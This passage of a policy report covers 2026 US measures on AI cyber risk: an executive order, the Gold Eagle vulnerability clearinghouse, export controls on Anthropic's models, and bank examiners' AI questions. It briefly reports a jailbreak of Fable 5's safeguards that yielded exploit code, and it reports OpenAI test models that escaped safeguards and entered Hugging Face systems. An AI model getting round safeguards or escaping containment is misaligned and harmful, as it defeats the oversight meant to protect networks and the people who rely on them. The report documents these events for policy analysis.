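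Baumgartner and Jones's account suggests that the Treasury's lead is fragile, because an attack on a power grid or a theft of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) would change the image and give other departments a better claim to lead. The account is weak as a forecast because it offers no way to know in advance which image will prevail. Baumgartner and Jones also give less attention to how a task becomes harder to move once an agency has acquired staff and formal duties for it.

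Moving responsibility from one agency to another can take more than a decade, as it did in trade policy, which Frazier recommends as a model for the National Cyber Director. The State Department led American trade negotiations until 1962, when Congress established a special representative in the president's office because it wanted diplomacy to weigh less in trade decisions. Congress did not give the representative's office primary responsibility for trade policy by law until the end of the 1970s.

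## June to August 2026: the executive order, the vulnerability clearinghouse and export controls

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, twelve days after he called off the May signing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mainly assigns tasks to federal departments. An executive order binds the departments that answer to the president, but it cannot impose a duty on a private company unless Congress has passed a law that allows it. Trump cited no such law, so AI developers take part only if they choose to.

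| Section | Task | Lead | Consults or coordinates with | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Defend national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | – | 2 July |
| 2(b) | Defend the Pentagon's own systems | Secretary of War (the defence secretary) | – | 2 July |
| 2(c) | Issue directives to civilian agencies; help small operators get AI security tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | Budget office, national security adviser, National Cyber Director | 2 July |
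| 2(d) | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, National Security Agency (NSA), CISA | 2 July |
| 2(e) | Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | Budget office | National Cyber Director, CISA | 2 July |
| 2(f) | Widen hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | – | 1 August |
| 3 | Design classified tests and a voluntary access framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA together | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser, Department of Commerce | 1 August |
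| 4 | Give priority to prosecuting AI-aided hacking | Attorney General | – | None |

A department that leads a task has to deliver it, while one listed only for consultation can comment but not veto it. Neither Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, nor the Department of Commerce leads a task, although Cairncross's office had negotiated the text with developers and Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests new models for the government. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Ferren suggests that the Treasury got its operational role because it may be one of the few places with capacity left after the cuts to federal cybersecurity staff.

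### What section 3 asks of developers

Section 3 defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber abilities pass a certain threshold. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly develop the classified tests, but the director of the NSA, the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, decides what counts as covered. It is unclear from the wording whether the director sets the threshold, judges each model against it, or both. The director must consult Cairncross, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other Pentagon officials as appropriate. Bessent is not on that list, so the Treasury helps write the tests but has no guaranteed say in which models are covered.

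Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. For example, if a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and software companies on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could start testing on about 1 September, two months before the public release. The order doesn't specify what happens if the testers find something alarming.

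Under section 3(c), officials cannot treat section 3 as authority for a compulsory licence, permit or clearance for new models. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves any power that a department already has under an act of Congress. Section 5 also gives private parties no right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue on the ground that officials were ignoring section 3(c).

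The biggest known change from the May draft was a shorter review. The draft allowed 90 days, and Ferren attributes its withdrawal to the length of that wait. The order cut the review by two months but kept most of the draft's other provisions. The cut is a serious problem for testers. Nguyen points out that a model that looks unremarkable alone can become a powerful hacking tool once someone builds it into an automated system with access to real networks, and testing such combinations takes time.

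Lawyers writing on Mondaq expected the voluntary framework to be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and invite national security scrutiny. Ferren also thought the leading developers would take part, if only to prevent stricter rules later.

### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, twelve days after its deadline. The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" but published no figures and named no participating companies. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported that the Treasury manages the clearinghouse, with contributions from CISA, the rest of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* noted that it is less clear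 who operates it from day to day.

Much of the clearinghouse's infrastructure belongs to other organisations. It receives reports through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), CISA's main tool for handling software flaws, which is run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The Treasury's flagship AI security project therefore depends heavily on CISA, the agency it displaced.

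Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that anyone can report a flaw through VINCE. A White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would also search for flaws itself using commercial models, including Anthropic's Mythos. In mid-August CISA and the Treasury released software that largely automates the first stage of checking. It takes in AI-generated reports in bulk, removes duplicates and helps confirm that the flaws are real. Reports that meet CISA's requirements then open a case in VINCE, according to Jamison (2026) in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

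People help set the priorities. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes an official as saying that a team of government and industry engineers would "triage, prioritize, and fix" flaws. The team's method for ranking flaws, the terms for joining and the terms for keeping reports confidential were still unpublished on 29 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

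The companies and volunteers who maintain software usually write the patches, and the organisations that use it install them. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. Gold Eagle can urge both groups to act quickly but cannot order them to. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies under other powers, but these generally do not apply to private companies. When Gold Eagle launched, officials were still building a system to share details of unpatched flaws without leaking them.

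### One flaw from report to patch

The administration does not appear to have published the full history of any flaw that passed through Gold Eagle. The institute's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), whose analysts handle VINCE cases, publishes notes on individual flaws. A recent note illustrates the route, although it is unclear whether Gold Eagle played any part in that case.

CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026) describes a mismatch in how Apple's file system and some programs compare file names. The file system can treat the German letter "ß" and the letters "ss" as the same, while programs that compare names character by character treat them as different. Suppose a program that unpacks archives is set never to overwrite a file called "pass.txt". If an attacker puts a file called "paß.txt" in an archive, the program finds no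 match and lets it through, and the computer then writes it over "pass.txt". In the worst case, this lets the attacker run code on the machine.

If someone used an AI model to find such a flaw and reported it to Gold Eagle, the software would first check whether others had already reported it. Validation would mean reproducing the overwrite on a real machine. CERT/CC would then open a case and privately contact the makers of every affected program it could identify. A single finder can rarely do this well, because the same mistake sat in archive tools, packaging systems and other software from several companies. If only one maker had known, its patch could have shown attackers how to exploit the others' products. In the actual case, several makers issued patches, and CERT/CC published its note on 16 November. Users are safe only once they install the update.

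Security specialists expected trouble at several of these stages. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris of the consultancy Luta Security warned that CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Dan Lorenc of the software security company Chainguard expected most people who find flaws to keep reporting them directly to the software's makers. Moussouris also worried that if so many unpatched flaws were stored in one place, a single break-in could expose them all.

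Speed matters because AI models can now turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. The security company Mandiant found in March that patches came on average seven days after exploits. Better sorting of vulnerability reports does not help a water utility that has no one to install the update.

Industry had also begun similar work. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software (code that anyone may use and change), had set up a programme, Akrites, with help from Anthropic and Microsoft. Chainguard had launched another, Athena, with partners including JPMorgan Chase. Alex Stamos, security chief of the company Corridor, saw no need for the government to join in and wanted CISA, Congress's original choice, restaffed instead. Lorenc was more favourable, and thought telling users about a flaw and what to do about it was a very important role for government. The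 government may know which flaws foreign spies and criminal gangs are likely to use, and private coordinators often do not.

That advantage is real, but Gold Eagle has not yet shown it publicly. A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create. There appears to be no public count of the flaws it has received, confirmed or helped to patch. Moussouris had urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because without one nobody would know whether the clearinghouse had helped.

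### Could a report get a bank into trouble?

Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, so they are likely sources of vulnerability reports. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that submitting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. A bank that reports a flaw in its payment software before a patch exists creates dated proof that it knew about the flaw. If criminals exploit it a month later, customers' lawyers and the bank's examiners will want to know what the bank did in the meantime.

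The main reply is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the act protects companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats and defences. It also offers confidentiality, some protection from regulatory enforcement and an antitrust exemption for companies that cooperate on security. Wiley Rein still advised companies to check whether the act fully covers what they do through Gold Eagle.

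The act addresses much of the worry about lawsuits over the report itself. It does less to address the worry about examiners, who have access to all of a bank's documents and could find the same unpatched system in its own files. Shane Barney, a former security chief of the US immigration service, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that companies had seen little detail about how the government would protect them. He wanted Congress to amend the law to protect companies that report in good faith.

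The act was also temporary. In February Congress had extended it only to 30 September 2026, though the administration wanted another ten years. At the launch a White House official said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal. A bank deciding whether to take part could not be sure the legal protection would last beyond September. Wiley Rein suggested writing protections into the contracts for joining. These would help with confidentiality but could not by themselves bar a lawsuit from a customer who had not signed one.

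### The August framework for testing models

On 4 August, three days after the order's second deadline, administration officials met representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia in Washington to go over a draft of the testing framework. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with a select group of companies that might take part. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. The White House announced no agreements, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

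By mid-August the government had a voluntary arrangement for reviewing models, and some of the largest developers had apparently accepted it. The threshold, the list of covered models and the names of the trusted partners remained secret. There is a case for keeping the tests secret, because attackers might learn what to aim for from a published test of hacking ability and developers might train their models to score low on it, but this does not require keeping everything else secret. No public document explains how a bank can become a trusted partner, and a small developer has to ask the government whether its unfinished model is covered. Fortune reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the arrangement.

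### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

By then the government had taken one model off the market without the framework. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work.

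At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Department of Commerce. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts Anthropic's time to comply at roughly 90 minutes.

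The cause was the weakness that Amazon's chief executive had raised with the White House. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a "jailbreak", and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code.

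More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. On the public evidence, they were probably right about this particular jailbreak. But Anthropic had a strong interest in the result of its own tests, and officials never published their reasons. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

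### Why this letter could compel

Unlike the order, the letter rested on an act of Congress. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad, with criminal penalties for exporting without one. Under the department's regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", which is how a rule about exports could apply to an engineer in San Francisco.

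Commerce normally changes its export rules by publishing a proposal and taking comments. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explained that the department can avoid that delay by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect immediately. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Section 3(c) of the order did not prevent this, because the licence requirement came from the 2018 act. But the requirement is hard to reconcile with that section's spirit, and Spencer Fane argued that the threat of such letters makes the voluntary framework coercive in practice.

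Several lawyers doubted that the 2018 act reached this far. A Fable 5 customer sends a question to a computer that Anthropic controls and gets an answer back, but the model stays where it is, so in their view nothing has been exported. This is the first objection in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* (Phillips-Robins, 2026). An essay in the Harvard Law Review considered whether the answers could count as exports, since users receive them. But Commerce had applied its licence requirement to the models themselves and had not identified any particular answers as controlled technology.

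Lawfare found the legal basis at least plausible on its face. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented because it targeted the mere use of a model. No court settled the matter while the controls lasted, because Anthropic complied and negotiated. Even a legally weak letter can make a company comply, because ignoring it immediately risks prosecution, and a lawsuit to overturn it may take months, during which a new model loses much of its commercial value.

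The decision also skipped the kind of consultation that the order required for the Treasury's clearinghouse. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the action and that none had to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic objected to the procedure as well as disputing the facts. It accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. That demand also shaped the later debate about a new regulator.

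### How the episode ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

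In return, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The company's own, longer list included letting officials test important new models and their safeguards before broad release, giving them a significant amount of computing power for research, and taking part in the Treasury's clearinghouse. Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane pointed out that the letter included no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

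While Commerce was deciding whether to lift the controls, Anthropic agreed to much of what the order had invited developers to do voluntarily. The company had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years, so it would probably have agreed to some of this anyway.

### OpenAI's Sol

Shortly before OpenAI was due to release GPT-5.6, the administration asked it to limit the launch, but is not known to have issued a legal order. The model came in three versions, of which Sol was the most capable. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". The company still agreed. On 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*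 (2026). WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported that OpenAI executives said they had sent officials a list of customers and received feedback on it, but could not explain how the White House made its choices.

OpenAI rated Sol below the most serious level on its own scale of cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI linked the staged launch to the order's testing framework, which did not exist yet. Quartz (2026) noted that the restrictions went beyond that framework, under which developers would be asked only to let their models be checked before release.

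CAISI, whose parent department is on the order's consultation list, tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The administration cleared the model on 7 July, and OpenAI released it to the public two days later. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His remark does not make clear whether the company changed Sol itself, its safeguards or only the release plan. OpenAI might have agreed to the government's request even in a calmer month, because it had been discussing the release with officials since before the action against Anthropic. But when the request came, its main competitor's best models had been offline for almost two weeks.

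## 2026: US banking regulators examine AI through the banks that use it

The Department of Commerce took Anthropic's models off the market with one letter. The three federal banking agencies (the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC) have no such power over AI developers, so in 2026 they questioned the banks that use AI. They needed no new law because their examiners can already look into all of a bank's affairs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in May 2025 that financial regulators oversaw AI mainly through existing laws, guidance and examinations, and that some had run examinations devoted to AI, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

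After Mythos, the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their systems, as Noonan, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 May in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*. The pause made some sense, because the staff who answer examiners' requests may also be the people who have to fix the flaws. But it also meant that examiners were learning less about those banks' defences when they had most reason to worry about them. In June Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that cyber examinations were continuing, according to PwC's *Regulator testimony, prediction markets and resolution reform* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because the pause applied only to some examinations and only at the largest banks.

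### What examiners asked

By June the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI in routine examinations. They wanted banks to map where they used it in higher-risk work such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening, according to The Standard's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Examiners also asked whether an AI system could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, whether the bank could shut the system down, and what the bank would do if the system failed. They asked whether suppliers and their subcontractors met the bank's own security standards. The article's sources described the questions as an effort to understand how banks were using AI, so a poor answer did not necessarily lead to a demand for change.

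A study by the information company Wolters Kluwer found most banks unprepared to stop an AI model that goes wrong or to report its failure, according to *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026). Cutting off a model's access is usually easier than handling the work it did. If the model screens payments for sanctions, for example, the bank must then either hold the payments or find people to check them. Examiners therefore ask about shutdown and contingency plans together.

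Two events then made the questions more urgent. In the summer, experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing safeguards and got into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and at other organisations. In October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as logging in to a computer and changing files.

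*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported on 13 October that three top American regulators were now questioning banks about advanced models. It named only the Federal Reserve, but the other two are probably the OCC and the FDIC. The questions included whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

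A defensive agent is a particular problem because it needs wide access to the network it protects, and anyone who takes control of it gets the same access. Chinese models raise a legal problem as well as a security one. Many are free to download, and when a bank runs one on its own computers, no outside company is performing a service under contract. Examiners can inspect how the bank uses the model, but they have no supplier to examine under the Bank Service Company Act.

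The strongest pressure over outage recovery that Anand and colleagues described came from European supervisors, who were pressing banks to improve their plans. The known questions from US regulators on the subject are those they asked in June about contingency plans. People familiar with the discussions expected that frontier models might force banks to spend heavily on recovering from cyberattacks.

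Nearly everything known about these examinations comes from anonymous sources, and the agencies keep their examination reports confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many banks gave unsatisfactory answers, or whether any received a matter requiring attention as a result. The agencies also have fewer people to follow up. Senator Warren's June letter to Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee, cited the Federal Reserve's plan to cut its supervision staff by 30%. In October Warren, the committee's top Democrat, asked regulators to scrap their new limits on supervisory criticism because of the risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

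State supervisors have been more open about their methods. In September their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use to examine banks' use of AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, though most of these banks also have a federal supervisor and few are among the largest.

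### The new guidance on model risk

On 17 April, ten days after Bessent and Powell met the bank chiefs, the three agencies issued SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of using models. They also withdrew the OCC's handbook booklet on the subject, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

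The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps much of the old method, including effective challenge and the three parts of validation. But it narrows the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell saw this as the agencies' attempt to reduce the number of systems covered and settle doubts about borderline cases.

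The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the FDIC had applied the old version to banks above $1 billion. A smaller bank may still need it if its models are unusually complex or widespread. How closely a bank checks a model should depend on how much business relies on it and what it is for. The bank may do little more than list and monitor a model with a minor role, but a model that determines how the bank measures its main financial risks needs rigorous checks. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but in urgent cases they may use it before validation if they tell users about its limits and add controls.

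The revised section on models bought from vendors is shorter. Banks should still test these models, but the 2011 advice to plan for the vendor withdrawing one is gone. Separate 2023 guidance on suppliers does cover the end of a contract. Two months after the revision, Commerce's letter led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within hours, which is the kind of event the 2011 advice covered.

The agencies also made the guidance explicitly unenforceable. A bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring it. Examiners can act only if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. Since November, the OCC and the FDIC have worked with a narrower definition of unsafe or unsound practices.

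### Why generative and agentic AI are outside it

The most disputed part of SR 26-2 is a footnote in which the agencies exclude generative AI, which produces material such as text and code, and agentic AI, which takes actions. Conventional machine learning, such as a system that estimates whether a borrower will repay, remains covered. The agencies' stated reason is that the excluded systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies leave each bank to choose suitable controls for these systems through its own risk management and governance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promises a public request for information on how banks use them.

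Despite the footnote, examiners can still review a bank's chatbot or coding agent under their general authority, rate the bank's technology and ask how the bank oversees its suppliers. Other laws also apply, such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give specific and accurate reasons. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants regulators to reject a model's complexity as an excuse for not giving them. But no federal document tells banks and examiners what good practice with these systems looks like. In a June letter to Bessent, Senator Mark Warner (2026) complained that many banks get AI through suppliers and then face examiners without clear expectations. He asked for guidance on how the 2023 rules for suppliers apply to AI.

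The exclusion has a reasonable technical case behind it. The guidance covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, which a bank can later check against events. A bank can compare forecast loan losses with actual ones, but it usually has no such right answer against which to check an agent that rewrites a program or answers a customer. The agent's developer may also change the underlying model after the bank has tested it. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, defends the agencies along these lines, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for any fixed framework and that banks still have to govern it.

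In an August submission to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, Better Markets argued that the exclusion leaves banks to "self-govern the highest-risk, least-understood systems with no rulebook" and called for it to be reversed. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* also finds that bankers must work out for themselves how to handle AI agents.

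The critics have the stronger argument about novelty. When few people understand a system, examiners need more shared questions to ask about it, and state supervisors published some questions five months after the federal agencies declined to. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, likewise argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have usable tools. Reversing the exclusion, though, would achieve less than Better Markets implies. It would give banks and examiners a shared vocabulary, but the guidance is unenforceable, so an examiner who wanted a dangerous AI agent shut down would still have to show a violation of law or meet the tests for financial harm.

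On 24 September, a bipartisan coalition of 26 state attorneys general wrote to the leaders of both parties in both chambers of Congress that recent incidents showed that unchecked AI development could threaten the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. They asked for a law requiring developers to proceed at "an intentional pace" and build in safety and transparency, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, added that such a law must not override state rules and must let the states enforce it.

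Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasted this appeal with the federal agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance. The contrast is fair, but SR 26-2 advises banks on the models they use, while the attorneys general want rules for the companies that build them. Even a much stricter version of the bank guidance would not provide such rules. The attorneys general also had an interest in the outcome, since they were asking for enforcement powers of their own.

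### What the Treasury and the Council can require

The Treasury had helped produce the detailed advice on AI that the banking agencies had not. On 18 February 2026 it announced a shared glossary and the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, according to Vixio's *United States Advances Artificial Intelligence Governance Architecture for Financial Services*. The framework adapts general advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, and the partnership behind it calls it "industry-led", according to Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*.

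A bank first completes a questionnaire on how far it has adopted AI. It then uses a matrix of 230 control objectives, sorted by stage of adoption, so a bank just starting with AI can begin with a smaller set. The objectives cover data, testing, monitoring, suppliers and consumer protection, among other subjects. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes this approach as more practical than earlier statements of principle.

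The framework is voluntary, and the Treasury cannot penalise a bank for ignoring it. It could still become a standard in practice. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* notes that state regulators look to such documents for best practice, and that many of the controls call for evidence meant to withstand a supervisory review. When an examiner asks how a bank manages AI, the bank can produce that evidence if it has adopted the controls, and otherwise must explain what it does instead. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, predicts something similar for the warnings that banks receive from Gold Eagle.

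The Financial Stability Oversight Council, the treasury secretary's council of senior financial regulators, has somewhat more legal power. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis. By a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary's, it can put a financial company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision and subject important payment and clearing systems to stricter oversight. But a company counts as financial for this purpose only if at least 85% of its revenue or assets come from financial activities, so an AI developer does not qualify. On most other matters the Council can only recommend. If it formally recommends a stricter standard to a member agency, the agency must adopt it or explain in writing why not.

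The Council has used none of these powers on AI. Its working group is meant to find good uses of AI for the agencies themselves and to support discussion with industry, according to PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI*. On 15 July members heard a presentation on the group's work and a briefing on four round tables with industry. The only vote recorded in the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026) approved the minutes of the previous meeting.

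### From the bank to the developer

Developers changed their behaviour under government pressure in 2026, but in the known cases the pressure came from outside banking supervision. Anthropic trained a new classifier after the Commerce Department's letter, and OpenAI limited the launch of Sol after a request from the administration. For bank examiners to have a similar effect, a bank would have to pass on their demands, and the developer would have to value the bank's business enough to comply.

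A bank can use its contract with an AI developer to seek notice before a model changes, limits on what the developer does with the bank's data, prompt reports of security incidents and a right to audit. The June question about suppliers and subcontractors gives banks a reason to seek such terms. A very large bank may get them, but a small one often receives AI inside software from the company that keeps its accounts and never negotiates with the developer. No AI developer is publicly known to have changed its terms because American bank examiners pressed its customers, although such contracts are usually confidential. First Data's customers won the right to leave without a fee in 1999 through an agreement that the agencies had made directly with the supplier.

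A bank can also refuse to buy an AI model. The nearest documented case followed the Hugging Face incident, which had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models, according to one source in Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). Several banks set up teams to examine their own systems. They limited how long agents could work, denied them access to passwords and separated them from critical systems. Banks had already been blocking outside companies' agents from operating inside customer accounts.

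The banks made these changes to their own systems, in response to an accident rather than an examiner's demand. Reuters did not report that OpenAI had altered a model to win the banks back. Lost sales might still influence a developer over time, though refusing a model also has disadvantages for the bank. In the spring, Anthropic would give the most capable model only to organisations it chose, and a bank without it risked leaving flaws in its own software that attackers could later find with a similar model. The seller of such a product has much of the bargaining power.

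Shared assessments, in which one reviewer checks a supplier and many banks rely on the result, could give banks more leverage over AI developers. A developer can ignore a questionnaire from one small bank much more easily than a common standard that hundreds of banks require. According to the U.S. Treasury (2026), participants in its April round table on cybersecurity discussed certification and validation across AI supply chains, and a reviewer could start from the 230 control objectives. In October Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan was urging other chief executives to join an American industry group on AI risks. But no shared assessment of a frontier developer by American banks appears to be public. Such an assessment would also date quickly, because a review of one model is weak evidence about its replacement a few months later.

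The remaining option is to examine the developer directly under the Bank Service Company Act. No US banking agency has publicly reported examining an AI developer as a bank supplier. An agency may have done so without publishing it, since the agencies share their reports on suppliers only with client banks, but none of the reporting on examiners' work in 2026 describes such an examination. The agencies do not appear to have said publicly whether answering a bank's prompts is a service covered by the Act, which applies mainly to clerical and bookkeeping services.

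Regulators may come closer to AI developers through the established technology companies that supply banks. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, told Congress in June that supervisors were focusing on technology service providers because smaller banks may depend on the same software, according to PwC. If one of these providers builds a frontier model into its accounting software, examiners can ask how it tested the model, what data the model can reach and how it would keep hundreds of banks running without the model. The developer would then have to satisfy a customer that serves many banks and may find it easier to switch to a rival model than to defend the current one to examiners.

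## 2023 to 2026: finance ministries and financial regulators in Britain, the European Union and Asia

American bank regulators can examine a technology supplier only over its work for banks, and no agency has publicly reported examining an AI developer on that basis. Britain and the European Union have given their financial regulators broader powers, through laws that allow direct oversight of suppliers on which much of the financial system depends. The EU also has an office that supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models. There is no public sign that Britain or the EU has used its financial law on a company whose main business is frontier models.

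### Britain leaves AI to existing regulators

In March 2023 the British government chose to have existing regulators oversee AI instead of creating a new one. Its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles for them to apply in their own fields, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. The principles had no legal force. Ministers reasoned that the danger of an AI system depends on its use, so financial regulators should judge AI in lending and medical regulators AI in hospitals. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the start of 2026.

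In finance, this left AI to the Bank of England, which supervises banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) describes the model risk principles that the Bank issued to banks in 2023. They apply to any technology and deliberately include factors relevant to AI, whereas the American agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their 2026 guidance.

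The FCA told firms in 2024 how its existing rules applied to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). It pointed in particular to the senior managers regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for their parts of a firm. The regulator therefore knows which executive is accountable if a bank's AI agent goes wrong.

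### MPs object to "wait and see"

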